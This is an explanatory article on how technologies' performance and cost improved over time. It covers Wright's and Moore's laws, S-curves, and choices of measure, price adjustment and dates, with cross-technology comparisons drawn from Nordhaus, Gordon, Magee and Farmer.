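# Which technologies kept improving for decades, why they did, and how to judge comparisons such as cars and chips

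## What an improvement curve is

An improvement curve plots a technology's performance or cost against time or the total number of units produced so far. Engineers and economists use these curves to compare technologies and estimate future costs. The quantity on the vertical axis, such as transistors per chip, dollars per watt or labour hours per aircraft, is called the measure.

Much of the interest in improvement curves comes from chips. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, estimated in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) that the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. The cost of each electronic function had fallen several thousand-fold. The number of components kept growing for decades afterwards, at a slower rate. Cars, houses and aeroplanes changed far less over the same years.

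In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost records for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, and found that many of the costs fell roughly exponentially, though beer's fell at a much lower percentage rate. They dispute Bill Gates's remark that "Exponential improvement – that is rare". Their sample included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, so it probably leans towards products that did well enough for someone to keep records. Even so, the puzzle about chips is mostly why they improved at such a high percentage rate for so long.

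### Percentages and doublings

A measure improves exponentially when it changes by the same percentage every year. That percentage is the improvement rate. At 10% a year, 100 becomes 110, then 121, then 133. Each step is larger than the last because the 10% applies to a larger number.

On an ordinary chart, a series that grows at a constant percentage rate looks flat for a long time and then seems to shoot upwards, even though the rate has not changed. A logarithmic scale removes this apparent take-off. On that scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much height as the step from 10 to 100. Constant percentage growth appears as a straight line, a higher percentage makes the line steeper, and a bend means that the rate has changed.

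The doubling time is the time a measure takes to double at a constant improvement rate. With the rate r written as a fraction,

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

and, going the other way, r = 2^(1/T) − 1 for a doubling time of T years. Take a doubling every two years. The yearly factor is the square root of 2, or 1.414, so the improvement rate is 41% a year. (It is not 50%, because the second year's growth acts on the first year's gains.) Fifty years hold 25 such doublings, and 2^25 is 33,554,432. Small differences in the rate become enormous over that span:

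| Improvement rate per year | Same change as a yearly fall in cost | Doubling time | Factor after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% | 23.4 years | 4.4 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 7.3 years | 117 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 3.8 years | about 9,100 |
| 41% | 29% | 2 years | about 33.6 million |
| 100% | 50% | 1 year | about 1.1 million billion |

If a dollar buys 41% more computing each year, the price of a fixed amount of computing falls by 29% a year. Both figures describe the same progress. Performance can rise by any percentage in a year, but a cost always falls by less than 100%, so comparing one technology's performance gain with another's cost decline requires converting one of them first.

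The annual rate of improvement also depends on whether we measure the width of a chip's components or their number. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, points out that components lie on a flat surface, so 25 doublings of their number require each one to become only 5,793 times narrower. Over fifty years, that is an improvement of 19% a year by width, or 41% a year by number.

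### Wright's aircraft

The best-known early improvement curve plots cost against production quantity rather than time. T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, began studying how cost varied with quantity in 1922 and published his results in 1936. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* describes Wright's graphs as having the cost of an aeroplane, or one component of that cost, on the vertical axis and the aeroplane's number in the production sequence on the horizontal axis. The cost dropped steeply at first, then more and more gently. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve looked like a straight line.

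A straight line on two logarithmic scales means that every doubling of one quantity goes with a fixed percentage change in the other. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) reports that in studies of aircraft assembly, the fourth plane took 80% of the direct labour of the second, the eighth 80% of the fourth, and the hundredth 80% of the fiftieth. Manufacturers call this an 80% curve, but its learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling of cumulative production, is 20%. On such a curve, the labour per plane halves by about the 9th plane, again by about the 74th and again by about the 640th. Each extra plane brings a smaller saving than the one before, although each doubling still cuts the labour per plane by 20%. The learning rate also differs between kinds of work. Hirschmann reports about 20% where three-quarters of the labour is assembly, and about 10% where three-quarters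 is machine work.

Wright had data on few aircraft. One of his series covered fewer than 150 and another fewer than 40. He also did not think that one learning rate applied everywhere. Colasuonno (1967) describes his findings in a US Air Force thesis, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. According to the thesis, Wright found that material and overhead costs fell as well as labour costs, and his total cost curve changed slope at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th unit, though the last two were far beyond the range of his data.

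The Second World War supplied longer series. Boeing's main plant in Seattle used 142,837 hours of direct labour on each of the first five production-version B-17 bombers, delivered in September 1941. By August 1944 it used 15,316 hours per aircraft. A straight line fitted to the logarithms gives a learning rate of 27.9%. Mishina, who calculated this rate, warns against trusting it because the errors around the line are correlated from month to month, which suggests that the simple formula leaves something out. Monthly output also rose from 5 aircraft to a peak of 362, which makes it hard to separate the effect of practice from the effect of scale.

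Wright's rule applied to the average cost of all units so far, whereas Hirschmann's example compares individual planes. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, guidance from the audit office of the US Congress, gives an example of Wright's version. If the first 10 units cost $100 on average and the average falls by 10% per doubling, the first 20 units average $90 and the first 40 average $81. Units 11 to 20 must then have averaged $80, which is 20% less than the first 10. After many units the two versions have almost the same slope and differ only in level, but for short production runs an analyst needs to know which one a quoted learning rate refers to.

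Wright's list of causes included more practised workers, fewer design changes to interrupt them, set-up time spread over more units, and tooling that let less skilled people do the work. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, observes that Wright took care not to call his result a learning curve. Later users did call it that, and they also widened the claim. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, Wright's conjecture concerned a given model of aeroplane made by a given plant. In 1966 the Boston Consulting Group gave the name "experience curve" to a similar pattern in overall cost, which BCG's *The Experience Curve* distinguishes from the older effect on direct labour. Today people apply Wright's law to whole industries over several generations of product.

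### Moore's chips

Moore published his first curve in a trade magazine in 1965, when he was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor. Fairchild was an early maker of integrated circuits, in which many transistors, resistors and other components share one piece of silicon. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) tracked the number of components per circuit at which each component was cheapest. Popular versions of Moore's law usually leave out this economic measure. Putting more components in a circuit spread the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but past a certain point so many circuits came out defective that the cost per component rose again.

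In 1965 that number was 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. He expected about 1,000 components by 1970, each at a tenth of the 1965 cost, and 65,000 by 1975.

Brooks finds only four real data points on the graph, at 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for the years 1962 to 1965. A fifth, for 1959, stands at one component, which is to say a single transistor from before integrated circuits existed. Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the article, instead describes five points from 1959 to 1964, in the internal Fairchild paper that became the article. On either account Moore extended at most six years of data by another ten. (One component in 1959, doubled sixteen times, comes to 65,536 in 1975, which matches his forecast.)

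The forecast held up. In 1975 Moore split the growth into factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, for a combined factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called device and circuit cleverness, mostly ways of wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. He expected the first two trends to continue, but cleverness to add only perhaps another factor of four, because the densest memory designs already left little space unused. So he lowered the forecast, writing that by the end of the decade the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years, rather than every year".

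The revision cut the improvement rate from 100% a year to 41%. Over ten years, that is the difference between a factor of 1,024 and a factor of 32. Carver Mead of Caltech named the observation Moore's law, and chips followed the slower, revised version, at two years or a little more per doubling, for most of the next half-century.

### When the two laws coincide

Neither man was proposing a formula for technology in general, but both findings have one. Nagy and colleagues write the generalised Moore's law as

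cost = A · exp(−mt)

where t is time in years, A is the cost at the start and m sets the speed of decline. A cost that falls 10% a year has m = −ln(0.9), or 0.105. Wright's law becomes

cost = B · X^(−w)

where X is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit and w sets the steepness. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−w)

and the 80% curve of the aircraft makers has w = 0.32.

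Read as statements about causes, the two formulas disagree sharply. Under the first, cost falls as the years pass, however little anyone makes. Under the second, a factory that stops producing stops getting cheaper. In the historical record the disagreement nearly vanishes, for a reason that the economist Sahal gave. Suppose cumulative production itself grows exponentially:

X = C · exp(gt)

Then time can be read off from production, as t = ln(X/C)/g. Putting this into Moore's law gives

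cost = A · exp(−(m/g) · ln(X/C)) = A · (X/C)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. The constants A and C merge into B.

If a cost falls 10% a year while cumulative production grows 40% a year, then m = 0.105 and g = ln(1.4) = 0.336, so w is about 0.31 and the learning rate is about 20%. Dividing 10 by 40 instead of using logarithms would give a w of 0.25 and understate the learning rate as 16%. The 20% figure can also be checked without algebra. At 40% growth, cumulative production doubles in just over two years, and a cost falling 10% a year drops by about a fifth in that time.

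Nagy and colleagues checked the relation on their 62 technologies. In almost every case cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the w fitted directly to each technology was close to the m/g calculated from its two growth rates. The series are short, between 10 and 39 years, and some fit an exponential poorly. Still, the agreement is close enough to show that a straight line on a Wright plot does not prove that production drives cost down, though it is often taken as proof. Any product whose cost and output both change at steady rates will produce such a line, whatever the cause.

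The two laws give different forecasts when growth in production changes. If growth in cumulative production in the example drops from 40% a year to 5%, Moore's law still has the cost falling 10% a year, or 65% over ten years. Wright's law, with the same w, has it falling 1.5% a year, or 14% over ten years. This difference is central to deciding whether to subsidise a young technology, but the two laws forecast about equally well over periods of steady growth, so past data from such periods cannot show which one to use.

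### The S-curve

Both formulas run on without end, and no physical measure can. A path with a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling off towards a limit is an S-curve. In a review of 25 forecasting studies, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, found it the most common shape among the growth curves that forecasters fitted. The simplest version is the logistic curve,

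Y = L / (1 + a · exp(−bt))

where Y is performance, L is the upper limit, and a and b fix the position and steepness. Early on, the term a · exp(−bt) is far larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and Y is very nearly (L/a) · exp(bt). That is plain exponential growth. The shortfall from the exponential equals the share of the limit already reached: 1% when Y is at 1% of L, 10% at a tenth, and half at the midpoint.

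Suppose a technology starts at one ten-thousandth of its limit, L, and at first doubles every two years. After about twenty years it reaches a tenth of the limit. By then it is about 10% below where steady exponential growth would have taken it, but a gap that small is scarcely visible on a logarithmic chart covering a thousandfold rise, so the record still looks like a straight line. Just over six years later, the technology is at half its limit and its percentage growth rate has halved. Someone fitting a curve at year twenty would have had almost no information about L, despite the long, clean record.

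Some S-curves show signs of their limit earlier than the logistic curve does. Tsai and colleagues give a second common form, the Gompertz curve, Y = L · exp(−a · exp(−bt)). Its proportional growth rate is b · ln(L/Y), which declines from the start, so the curve bends throughout on a logarithmic chart. Decades of steady percentage growth are therefore evidence against a Gompertz curve, but very weak evidence against a logistic one.

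The shape of a curve is also weak evidence about its cause, even when the curve fits the data well. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, derives exponential, logistic and power-law learning curves (Wright's law is a power law) from one mathematical model by changing its assumptions about how a learner masters new situations. He also shows that different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape.

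A bend in the line is also ambiguous, because improvement may be leveling off at the top of an S-curve or continuing at a slower, steady rate. A chart can't distinguish the two in the first few years after the bend. In Moore's 1975 accounting, one source of progress was nearing its ceiling while two others continued. The total then settled onto a new straight line with a lower slope.

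## Choosing what to measure

Anyone who draws an improvement curve first makes four choices: which service the technology delivers, which measure stands for that service, how to adjust the prices, and when to start and stop. Each choice can change the improvement rate severalfold, even if the data are correct.

### The service

People buy candles, lamp oil and electricity to see after dark. That service has hardly changed since antiquity, even though the products have changed completely, which makes light a good test of price statistics. The economist William Nordhaus ran this test in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994) by pricing light itself, in lumen-hours. A lumen is a unit of light output, and a traditional 60-watt bulb gives off 860 of them, so it takes about 70 minutes to produce 1,000 lumen-hours.

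For a lamp that burns fuel, the core of the calculation is

price of a lumen-hour = price of a unit of fuel / lumen-hours from a unit of fuel

Nordhaus ran experiments to find the second quantity for ancient light sources. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 9 kg of wood over three hours and recorded the firelight with a Minolta light meter. He then repeated the test with a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil.

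Dividing the price of light by an hourly wage gives the hours of work needed to buy it, which allows comparisons between societies with different money or none. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) gives these hours from 100,000 BCE to 1992. The figure for the earliest period is about 58 hours, mostly spent gathering wood. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) gives figures for later periods and a similar amount of light, what a 75-watt bulb produces in an hour. A Babylonian had to work 41 hours for it, an American colonist about five hours, and an American with a compact fluorescent lamp in 1992 less than a second.

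Much of the gain came from getting more light out of the same energy. Human Progress' *lighting costs near nothing now* gives Nordhaus's figures:

| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti candle | 0.10 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent lamp, 1992 | 68.3 |

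A curve for a single product leaves out the gain that comes when something better replaces it. The filament bulb improved by 1.6% a year between 1883 and 1990. A series for electric light that runs just two years longer, switching to the compact fluorescent lamp in 1992, improves by 3.0% a year.

A conventional price index has the same weakness. It tracks the prices of candles, kerosene or electricity, but tends to miss the extra light buyers get for their money when they switch from one to the next. Nordhaus found that a conventional index overstates the growth in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Spread over nearly two centuries, that is an error of just under 4% a year, which is easy to overlook in any one year.

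The price of a service also depends on several technologies. Our World in Data attributes the falling price of light during most of the twentieth century to cheaper electricity, since bulbs barely improved. Someone who wants to know how cheap light has become can ignore this, but it matters for forecasting the next generation of bulbs, because much of the past gain came from power stations.

### The measure

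Nordhaus later measured the cost of calculation, as he had done for light. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) sets the speed of a person working by hand at 1, which is roughly someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. The series runs from 1850 to 2006 and draws on 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to Dell PCs. To get the cost of a calculation, Nordhaus spread each machine's price over its use and added operating costs. He assumed a 10% real interest rate, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year.

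No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC. Nordhaus used the speed of addition for devices up to about 1944, then formulas that combined arithmetic speed with memory and other features, then instructions per second, and finally benchmarks, which time a computer on a fixed set of tasks. He rescaled each measure to join the one before it. Errors could build up with each join, so he checked the final result directly by having a PC perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this test, and 410 billion times as fast by the joined measures. The test covers only arithmetic, but the two figures agree very well for such a large range.

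Between 1850 and 2006, the amount of computing that a dollar buys, adjusted for general inflation, rose about 7 trillion-fold, or 21% a year. Measured against wages instead of prices, it rose 73 trillion-fold, or 23% a year. Using wages raises the total tenfold but the annual rate by only two percentage points.

The early data are poor, so it helps that the series is long. Estimates of the performance of pre-1945 machines differ by as much as a factor of three. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* also notes that the data in an earlier version of the study appear to be orders of magnitude away from other sources, and that AI Impacts had not investigated why. Even a tenfold error at one end of a 156-year series would change the improvement rate by less than two percentage points, whereas the same error in a ten-year series would obscure the rate.

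Over short periods the choice of benchmark matters more. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers, tested over eleven months in 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar improved by 27% a year on one and 46% on the other. The two sets of scores were closely correlated, and the benchmarks' publishers could not explain the gap. Both rates have wide margins of error, as expected with only eleven months of data. But between 1992 and 2002, one of these benchmarks still showed slower progress than Nordhaus's own index, 68% a year compared with 86%. Over the decade, that amounts to an improvement of about 180 times on the benchmark and nearly 500 times on his index.

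Two measures can even move in opposite directions. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the work on computing costs to 2022, using benchmarks of computers' main processors. Some of their scores record how fast a system finishes one task, and others how many tasks it completes in a given time. Having several cores raises the second kind of score more, because the cores can work on different tasks at once. Between 2015 and 2022, the cost of computing rose by 15% a year on one of the single-task scores and fell by 11% a year on one of the many-task scores. Computing could therefore have become more expensive for a user whose program runs on a single core, but cheaper for a company running thousands of separate jobs.

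(Both studies print logarithmic rates, which the figures here convert to ordinary percentages. Coyle and Hampton's average decline of 19.5% for 2000 to 2005 uses logarithms to base 10 and means that the cost fell by 36% a year.)

### Airliners, by speed and by cost

Measured by speed, airliners improved a lot when jets replaced propellers and then stopped improving. *Commercial Aircraft* (Gordon, 1990) uses operating records from US airlines, in which the propeller-driven DC-7 averaged 286 miles per hour and the DC-8 jet that replaced it averaged 479. The Boeing 767, new in 1982, averaged 462. *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975* (Mowery, 2015) finds that cruising speed levelled off in the same way.

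The same aircraft did improve when measured by cost. The speed of four-engined jets stayed flat between 1960 and 1965, but their operating cost fell from about 1.7 cents to 1.15 cents per seat-mile (one seat carried one mile), or 7.5% a year. Manufacturers fitted better engines, reshaped wings to reduce drag and lengthened fuselages. The DC-8 grew from 123 seats to 251.

Fuel use per seat-mile also kept falling within the same aircraft model. According to Boeing figures reproduced by Gordon, a 737-200 built in 1983 burned 9% less fuel per seat-mile than one built in 1968. The saving was 20% for the 727-200 between 1967 and 1983, and 22% for the 747-200 between 1971 and 1983. Some of this came from fitting more seats. The 737's fuel use per mile flown fell by only about 1%. Gordon considers the loss of comfort minor because thinner seats freed some of the space needed, but passengers did lose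 some leg room.

Airliner flight times stopped improving around 1960, but the cost of providing a flight kept falling. The right measure depends on its purpose. Speed matters to a traveller deciding whether a day trip is possible, and cost per seat-mile matters to an airline setting fares. Comparisons between cars and chips also depend on which measure is chosen.

### The price adjustment

The official US price index for aircraft compared what airlines paid for the same model in consecutive years. When Douglas replaced the DC-7 with the jet-powered DC-8, the index did not compare the two planes, so it missed most of the benefit airlines got from jet engines.

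Gordon wanted a quality-adjusted price, the price of a fixed amount of service. He reasoned that an airline buys an aircraft for its net revenue, which is income from fares minus operating costs. If a new model costs 10% more than the old one and earns 10% more, the quality-adjusted price has not changed. If it earns 30% more, the price has fallen. In his comparison for 1965, a DC-8 cost 2.7 times as much as a DC-7 and earned about 20 times as much net revenue, so the price of a given earning capacity had fallen by 87%. (He then adjusts further for diminishing returns.) As a check he repeated the exercise with second-hand prices, which show how much more buyers would pay for the newer model. The results, before any allowance for inflation, differ greatly from the official index:

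| Price index for new aircraft | Yearly change, 1947–72 | Yearly change, 1972–83 |
|---|---|---|
| Official | +3.5% | +8.8% |
| Quality-adjusted, by net revenue | −5.6% | +5.2% |
| Quality-adjusted, by second-hand prices | −7.7% | +4.3% |

After 1972 even the adjusted prices rose, but more slowly than general prices, which were rising by more than 7% a year. Relative to other goods, aircraft of a given quality were still getting cheaper by roughly 2% to 3% a year, compared with 8% to 10% before 1972. Progress had slowed sharply but had not stopped by 1983, when Gordon's data end.

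Quality adjustment involves judgement, and its results depend on conditions unrelated to the aircraft. A Boeing 747 cost three times as much as the 707 it replaced. At 1972 fuel prices, wages and seating, it earned 2.9 times as much, so it was not better value. At 1977 prices, with more seats installed, it earned five times as much. The method also becomes unreliable when the older model barely breaks even. Gordon estimated that the DC-7 earned only about $106,000 a year, so a modest error in that figure would greatly change the factor of 20.

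Official statistics for computers have shown a similar gap. From 1969 to 2004, the US government's index for computers fell by 17% to 21% a year relative to general prices (Nordhaus's table and text give different figures), while Nordhaus's measure of the cost of computing fell by about 40% a year. He gives two reasons. First, the official method priced a computer's components and features without testing its performance. Second, a computer does more than compute. In late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor, and the disk drives, case and software that made up the rest were probably not getting cheaper as fast. The 40% rate is therefore right for calculation but would be too fast for the whole machine.

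Prices also have to be the ones buyers actually paid. In 1952 Pan American paid $1.27 million for each of its DC-6Bs, while United paid $0.86 million. In 1981 Delta paid a third more for each 727-200 than American did. Gordon could not tell how much of these differences came from optional equipment and how much from contract terms. A curve that switches from one buyer's price to another's, or from a list price to a discounted one, can show a large improvement when the technology has not improved.

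Even a true selling price differs from the cost of production because it includes the seller's margin. Suppose a product costs $100 to make for five years while competition pushes its price from $150 down to $110. The price falls by 6% a year without any technical progress. Something similar probably happened in cloud computing, where companies rent out computers over the internet. Coyle and Hampton report that British prices fell fastest around late 2013, when new competition entered the market. Rising margins can also hide progress. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI may have helped raise the price of chips that do well on the benchmark whose cost rose after 2015.

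Subsidies distort the measured improvement rate mainly when they change. A steady 30% subsidy lowers every price in a series by the same proportion and doesn't change the rate, whereas one that begins halfway through looks like a sudden advance. Other public support doesn't appear in the price at all. Mowery shows that many improvements in airliners came from research paid for by the armed services or done in government laboratories, and that governments also paid much of the cost of airfields and air traffic control. The cost of developing a new airliner rose by nearly 20% a year after inflation between 1930 and 1970, from about $3 million for the DC-3 to nearly $2 billion for the 747. Operating cost per seat-mile measures the cost of flying an airliner well, but it leaves out much of what society spent to develop it.

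### The start and end dates

Light shows how far the dates alone can change a rate. Big Think quotes the writer Matt Ridley's figures for the light that an hour's average wage would buy: 24 lumen-hours in 1750 BC, 186 in 1800, 4,400 in 1880 and 531,000 in 1950. From these four numbers one can calculate very different rates:

| Period | Total factor | Improvement rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 BC to 1800 | 7.8 | 0.06% |
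| 1750 BC to 1950 | about 22,000 | 0.27% |
| 1800 to 1950 | about 2,900 | 5.4% |
| 1880 to 1950 | 121 | 7.1% |

These rates include wage growth because they measure light per hour of work. The 0.27% figure is calculated correctly, but it averages more than three thousand years of near-stagnation with 150 years of rapid change, so it doesn't match the rate in either period.

Computing has the same kind of break. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a clerk with a pencil. Electronic machines then replaced them. A statistical test dates the change of trend to 1944, though it can't distinguish that year from neighboring ones. Computing per dollar improved by about 57% a year from 1945 to 2006, compared with 21% a year over the whole series, which starts in 1850. The rapid improvement therefore began well before integrated circuits and Moore's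 law.

The end date also matters. Averaged over Coyle and Hampton's four benchmarks, the cost of computing on main processors fell by 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% a year from 2005 to 2015 and 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. Anyone who stopped measuring in 2005 would have reported a rate that was about to halve. Continuing to 2022 but measuring only main processors would have left out graphics chips, which took over much of the heaviest work and on which the cost of computing was still falling by about 17% a year.

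Measuring from the first crude prototype usually exaggerates progress. Suppose a product gets 10% cheaper every year for 20 years after it goes on sale, and that a hand-built prototype two years earlier cost ten times as much as the first version sold. Including the prototype raises the average annual fall in cost from 10% to 18%, even though no customer could have bought it. The first version on general sale is a safer starting point, and recalculating the rate from a few years earlier and later shows how much it depends on that choice.

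### Measures chosen because they rose

Most technologies have dozens of measurable features, and some will have improved quickly by chance or because engineers concentrated on them. Anyone who looks through them all and plots only the fastest-improving one will get an impressive curve even from an ordinary technology.

Engineers often measure an airliner's performance by multiplying its number of seats by its cruising speed. By this measure, performance rose twentyfold between 1933 and 1970, while the cost per seat-mile fell tenfold. The measure fairly reflects how much work one aircraft can do, but it somewhat overstates progress, because an aircraft with twice as many seats scores twice as high even if each seat costs as much to fly as before.

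When a measure becomes a target, people design for it. The performance of the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list grew by 87% a year between 1993 and 2006, faster than that of the smaller machines in Nordhaus's series. Nordhaus thinks builders probably tuned these supercomputers to the list's benchmark, and notes that they were less versatile than PCs. Developers may also tune AI models to benchmarks, which would make AI prices based on benchmark scores less reliable.

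The best protection against a measure picked to flatter a technology is to use one that people cared about before anyone knew how it would change. Moore's 1965 forecast was about the number of components per chip, and chip makers were still using that count decades later. If no such measure exists, a reader can check whether a second measure of the same service shows a similar trend.

### A checklist for any published curve

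1. What do buyers want the technology for, and does the measure track that?
2. Does the curve follow one product, or everything that has delivered the service?
3. Is there another reasonable measure that rose much more slowly or stalled?
4. Are the prices list prices, prices paid or production costs, and did margins or subsidies change along the way?
5. How did the author adjust for quality, and would different weights change the result?
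6. Did the author remove inflation, and by comparing with prices or with wages?
7. Why does the curve start and end where it does, and what happens to the rate if the dates move by a few years?
8. Is the rate a rise in performance, a fall in cost or a logarithm?

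## Comparing rates across technologies

We can use improvement rates to compare technologies that have little else in common, because a percentage per year means the same thing for an engine as for a hard disk. Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, began collecting these rates in 2003 to see how other technologies compared with Moore's law, according to MIT News. Much of the evidence on this question comes from him and his colleagues.

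### Information and energy

Magee and Heebyung Koh sorted technologies by whether they store, move or transform information or energy. They studied information in 2006 and extended the work to energy in *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008). A hard disk stores information, a cable moves it and a computer transforms it. A battery, a power line and an engine do the same for energy. Most of the measures divide something users want by something they must give up, as in watt-hours per kilogram of battery or calculations per second per dollar. Koh and Magee used the best value available at each time, whatever device achieved it, so their battery series runs continuously from lead-acid to lithium-polymer cells.

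Most of the 14 series cover more than a century. The information measures improved by 19% to 37% a year, and the energy measures by 3% to 13%. Over a hundred years, an improvement of 3% a year multiplies a measure by 19, while 19% a year multiplies it by about 36 million.

The long data series are evidence against the popular explanation that energy technologies improved more slowly because they are older and have used up their easy gains. Information technologies were already improving faster in the early decades, and most of the energy measures showed no sign of levelling off. The clear exception was engine power per dollar, which hardly rose in the last 60 years of the data. Koh and Magee suggest that rules on fuel use, noise and emissions raised the cost of engines. If so, buyers were getting cleaner and quieter engines, an improvement that power per dollar does not measure.

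Energy rates also varied a great deal with the measure. Power lines improved by 13% a year when Koh and Magee multiplied the power carried by the distance, but by only 4% a year when they divided the result by construction cost. Lines that carry more power further also cost more to build. (The cost data are poor, as Koh and Magee admit, but they think the slow rise is real.)

A technology that improves quickly may still perform poorly and take decades to catch up with its rivals. The energy that a kilogram of capacitor can store rose by 15% a year, compared with 3% for batteries, but by 2005 the best capacitors still stored only about a hundredth as much as the best batteries. If both rates continued, capacitors would need about 40 years to match batteries.

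### Thirty measured technologies

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, divided technology more finely, into domains. A domain is a set of products that perform one function using one body of scientific knowledge, so filament bulbs and LEDs belong to different domains. In each of the 28 domains they studied, a straight line on a logarithmic scale, plotted against time, accounted for more than 70% of the variation in performance. The number of patents was a less reliable guide to performance than time. In nine domains, a power law relating performance to patents accounted for less than half of the variation.

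*Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) gives the range of measured rates as 3.1% to 65% a year, but the upper figure understates the yearly improvement. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) covers the same 28 domains and gives each rate as an exponent k, which plays the same role for rising performance as m does in the generalised Moore's law. A k of 0.65 multiplies performance by exp(0.65), or 1.92, each year, so the fastest domain improved by 92% a year. For the slowest domain, a k of 0.031 is still about 3.1% a year.

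Triulzi and Magee (2020) published the underlying data in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, adding hybrid corn and permanent magnets. The median of the 30 domains improved by 16% a year, a rate that doubles performance in just under five years. Hybrid corn was the slowest, at 1.2% a year.

The table compares some of these rates with Koh and Magee's. Triulzi and Magee's k values are converted to ordinary percentages, and Koh and Magee's rates are given as printed. Triulzi and Magee fitted their lines only to record-breaking values and, where a series was long enough, only to values from after 1976. The table shows all the years the data cover, so a few of the rates may describe only the later part of those years.

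| Technology | Measure | Years covered | Improvement rate per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, all devices | calculations per second per dollar | 1890–2004 | 31% | Koh and Magee |
| Electronic computing | calculations per second | 1943–2007 | 39% | Triulzi and Magee |
| Processor chips | transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 44% | Triulzi and Magee |
| Data storage, all devices | information stored per dollar | 1920–2004 | 26% | Koh and Magee |
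| Hard disks | megabits per cubic centimetre | 1970–2003 | 38% | Triulzi and Magee |
| DNA sequencing | base pairs per dollar | 1970–2004 | 34% | Triulzi and Magee |
| Solar modules | watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 10% | Triulzi and Magee |
| Batteries, all types | watt-hours per kilogram | 1884–2005 | 2.8% | Koh and Magee |
| Batteries, all types | watt-hours per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7.3% | Triulzi and Magee |
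| Filament bulbs | lumen-hours per dollar | 1883–1990 | 4.6% | Triulzi and Magee |
| LEDs | lumens per lamp | 1972–2009 | 44% | Triulzi and Magee |
| Power lines | watts carried × kilometres | 1889–2005 | 13% | Koh and Magee |
| Power lines | watts carried × kilometres per dollar | 1889–2005 | 4.3% | Koh and Magee |
| Combustion engines | watts per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 5.9% | Triulzi and Magee |
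| Engines, all types | watts per dollar | 1896–2002 | 6.4% | Koh and Magee |
| Electric motors | watts per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3.1% | Triulzi and Magee |

None of these series gives the price of lithium-ion batteries, which people usually want when they ask how fast batteries are improving. Koh and Magee tracked stored energy per dollar for batteries in general and found that it rose 3.1% a year from 1950 to 2005. Lead-acid batteries were still the cheapest at the end of that period, so the series stops before lithium-ion cells became cheap.

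In the two lighting rows, the filament bulb series measures light per dollar, but the LED series measures light per lamp, which leaves out the price and rises whenever a manufacturer makes a bigger lamp. The rows therefore do not show that LEDs improved ten times as fast as filament bulbs.

Several of the highest rates come from measures that multiply multiple improvements together. Triulzi and Magee's rate for 3D printing, 46% a year from five data points, is for printing speed times build volume, divided by layer thickness, machine size and cost. If all five had improved equally, each would have improved by only 7.8% a year. The measure for optical fibre, the fastest domain, combines data rate, distance and cost, which would each have improved by 24% a year if they had improved equally. Processors are measured by a single count, transistors per chip, so their 44% is more impressive than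 the 46% for 3D printing. The rate for airliners, 13% a year, is for passengers multiplied by speed, and its data end in 1975.

### The fastest and the longest-lasting

A list ranked by annual rate puts optical fibre far ahead of communication links and power lines, although fibre's total gain over the period measured is much smaller. Fibre improved by 92% a year from 1988 to 2002, a total gain of about 9,000 times in 14 years. In Koh and Magee's series, the amount of information that a communication link could carry rose by only 19% a year, but it grew more than 100 billion times between 1850 and 2004. Power lines improved more slowly still, but gained more than a million times in 116 years.

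Cost records show that few technologies improve quickly for a long time. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compiles yearly costs for 53 improving technologies. Five became cheaper by 30% a year or more: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes. The next fastest was polyester fibre, at 11% a year. The series for DNA sequencing and laser diodes cover only 13 years, and the one for hard disks covers 20. Only transistors and memory chips kept up such a rate for more than 35 years. Transistors fell in cost by 39% a year over 38 years.

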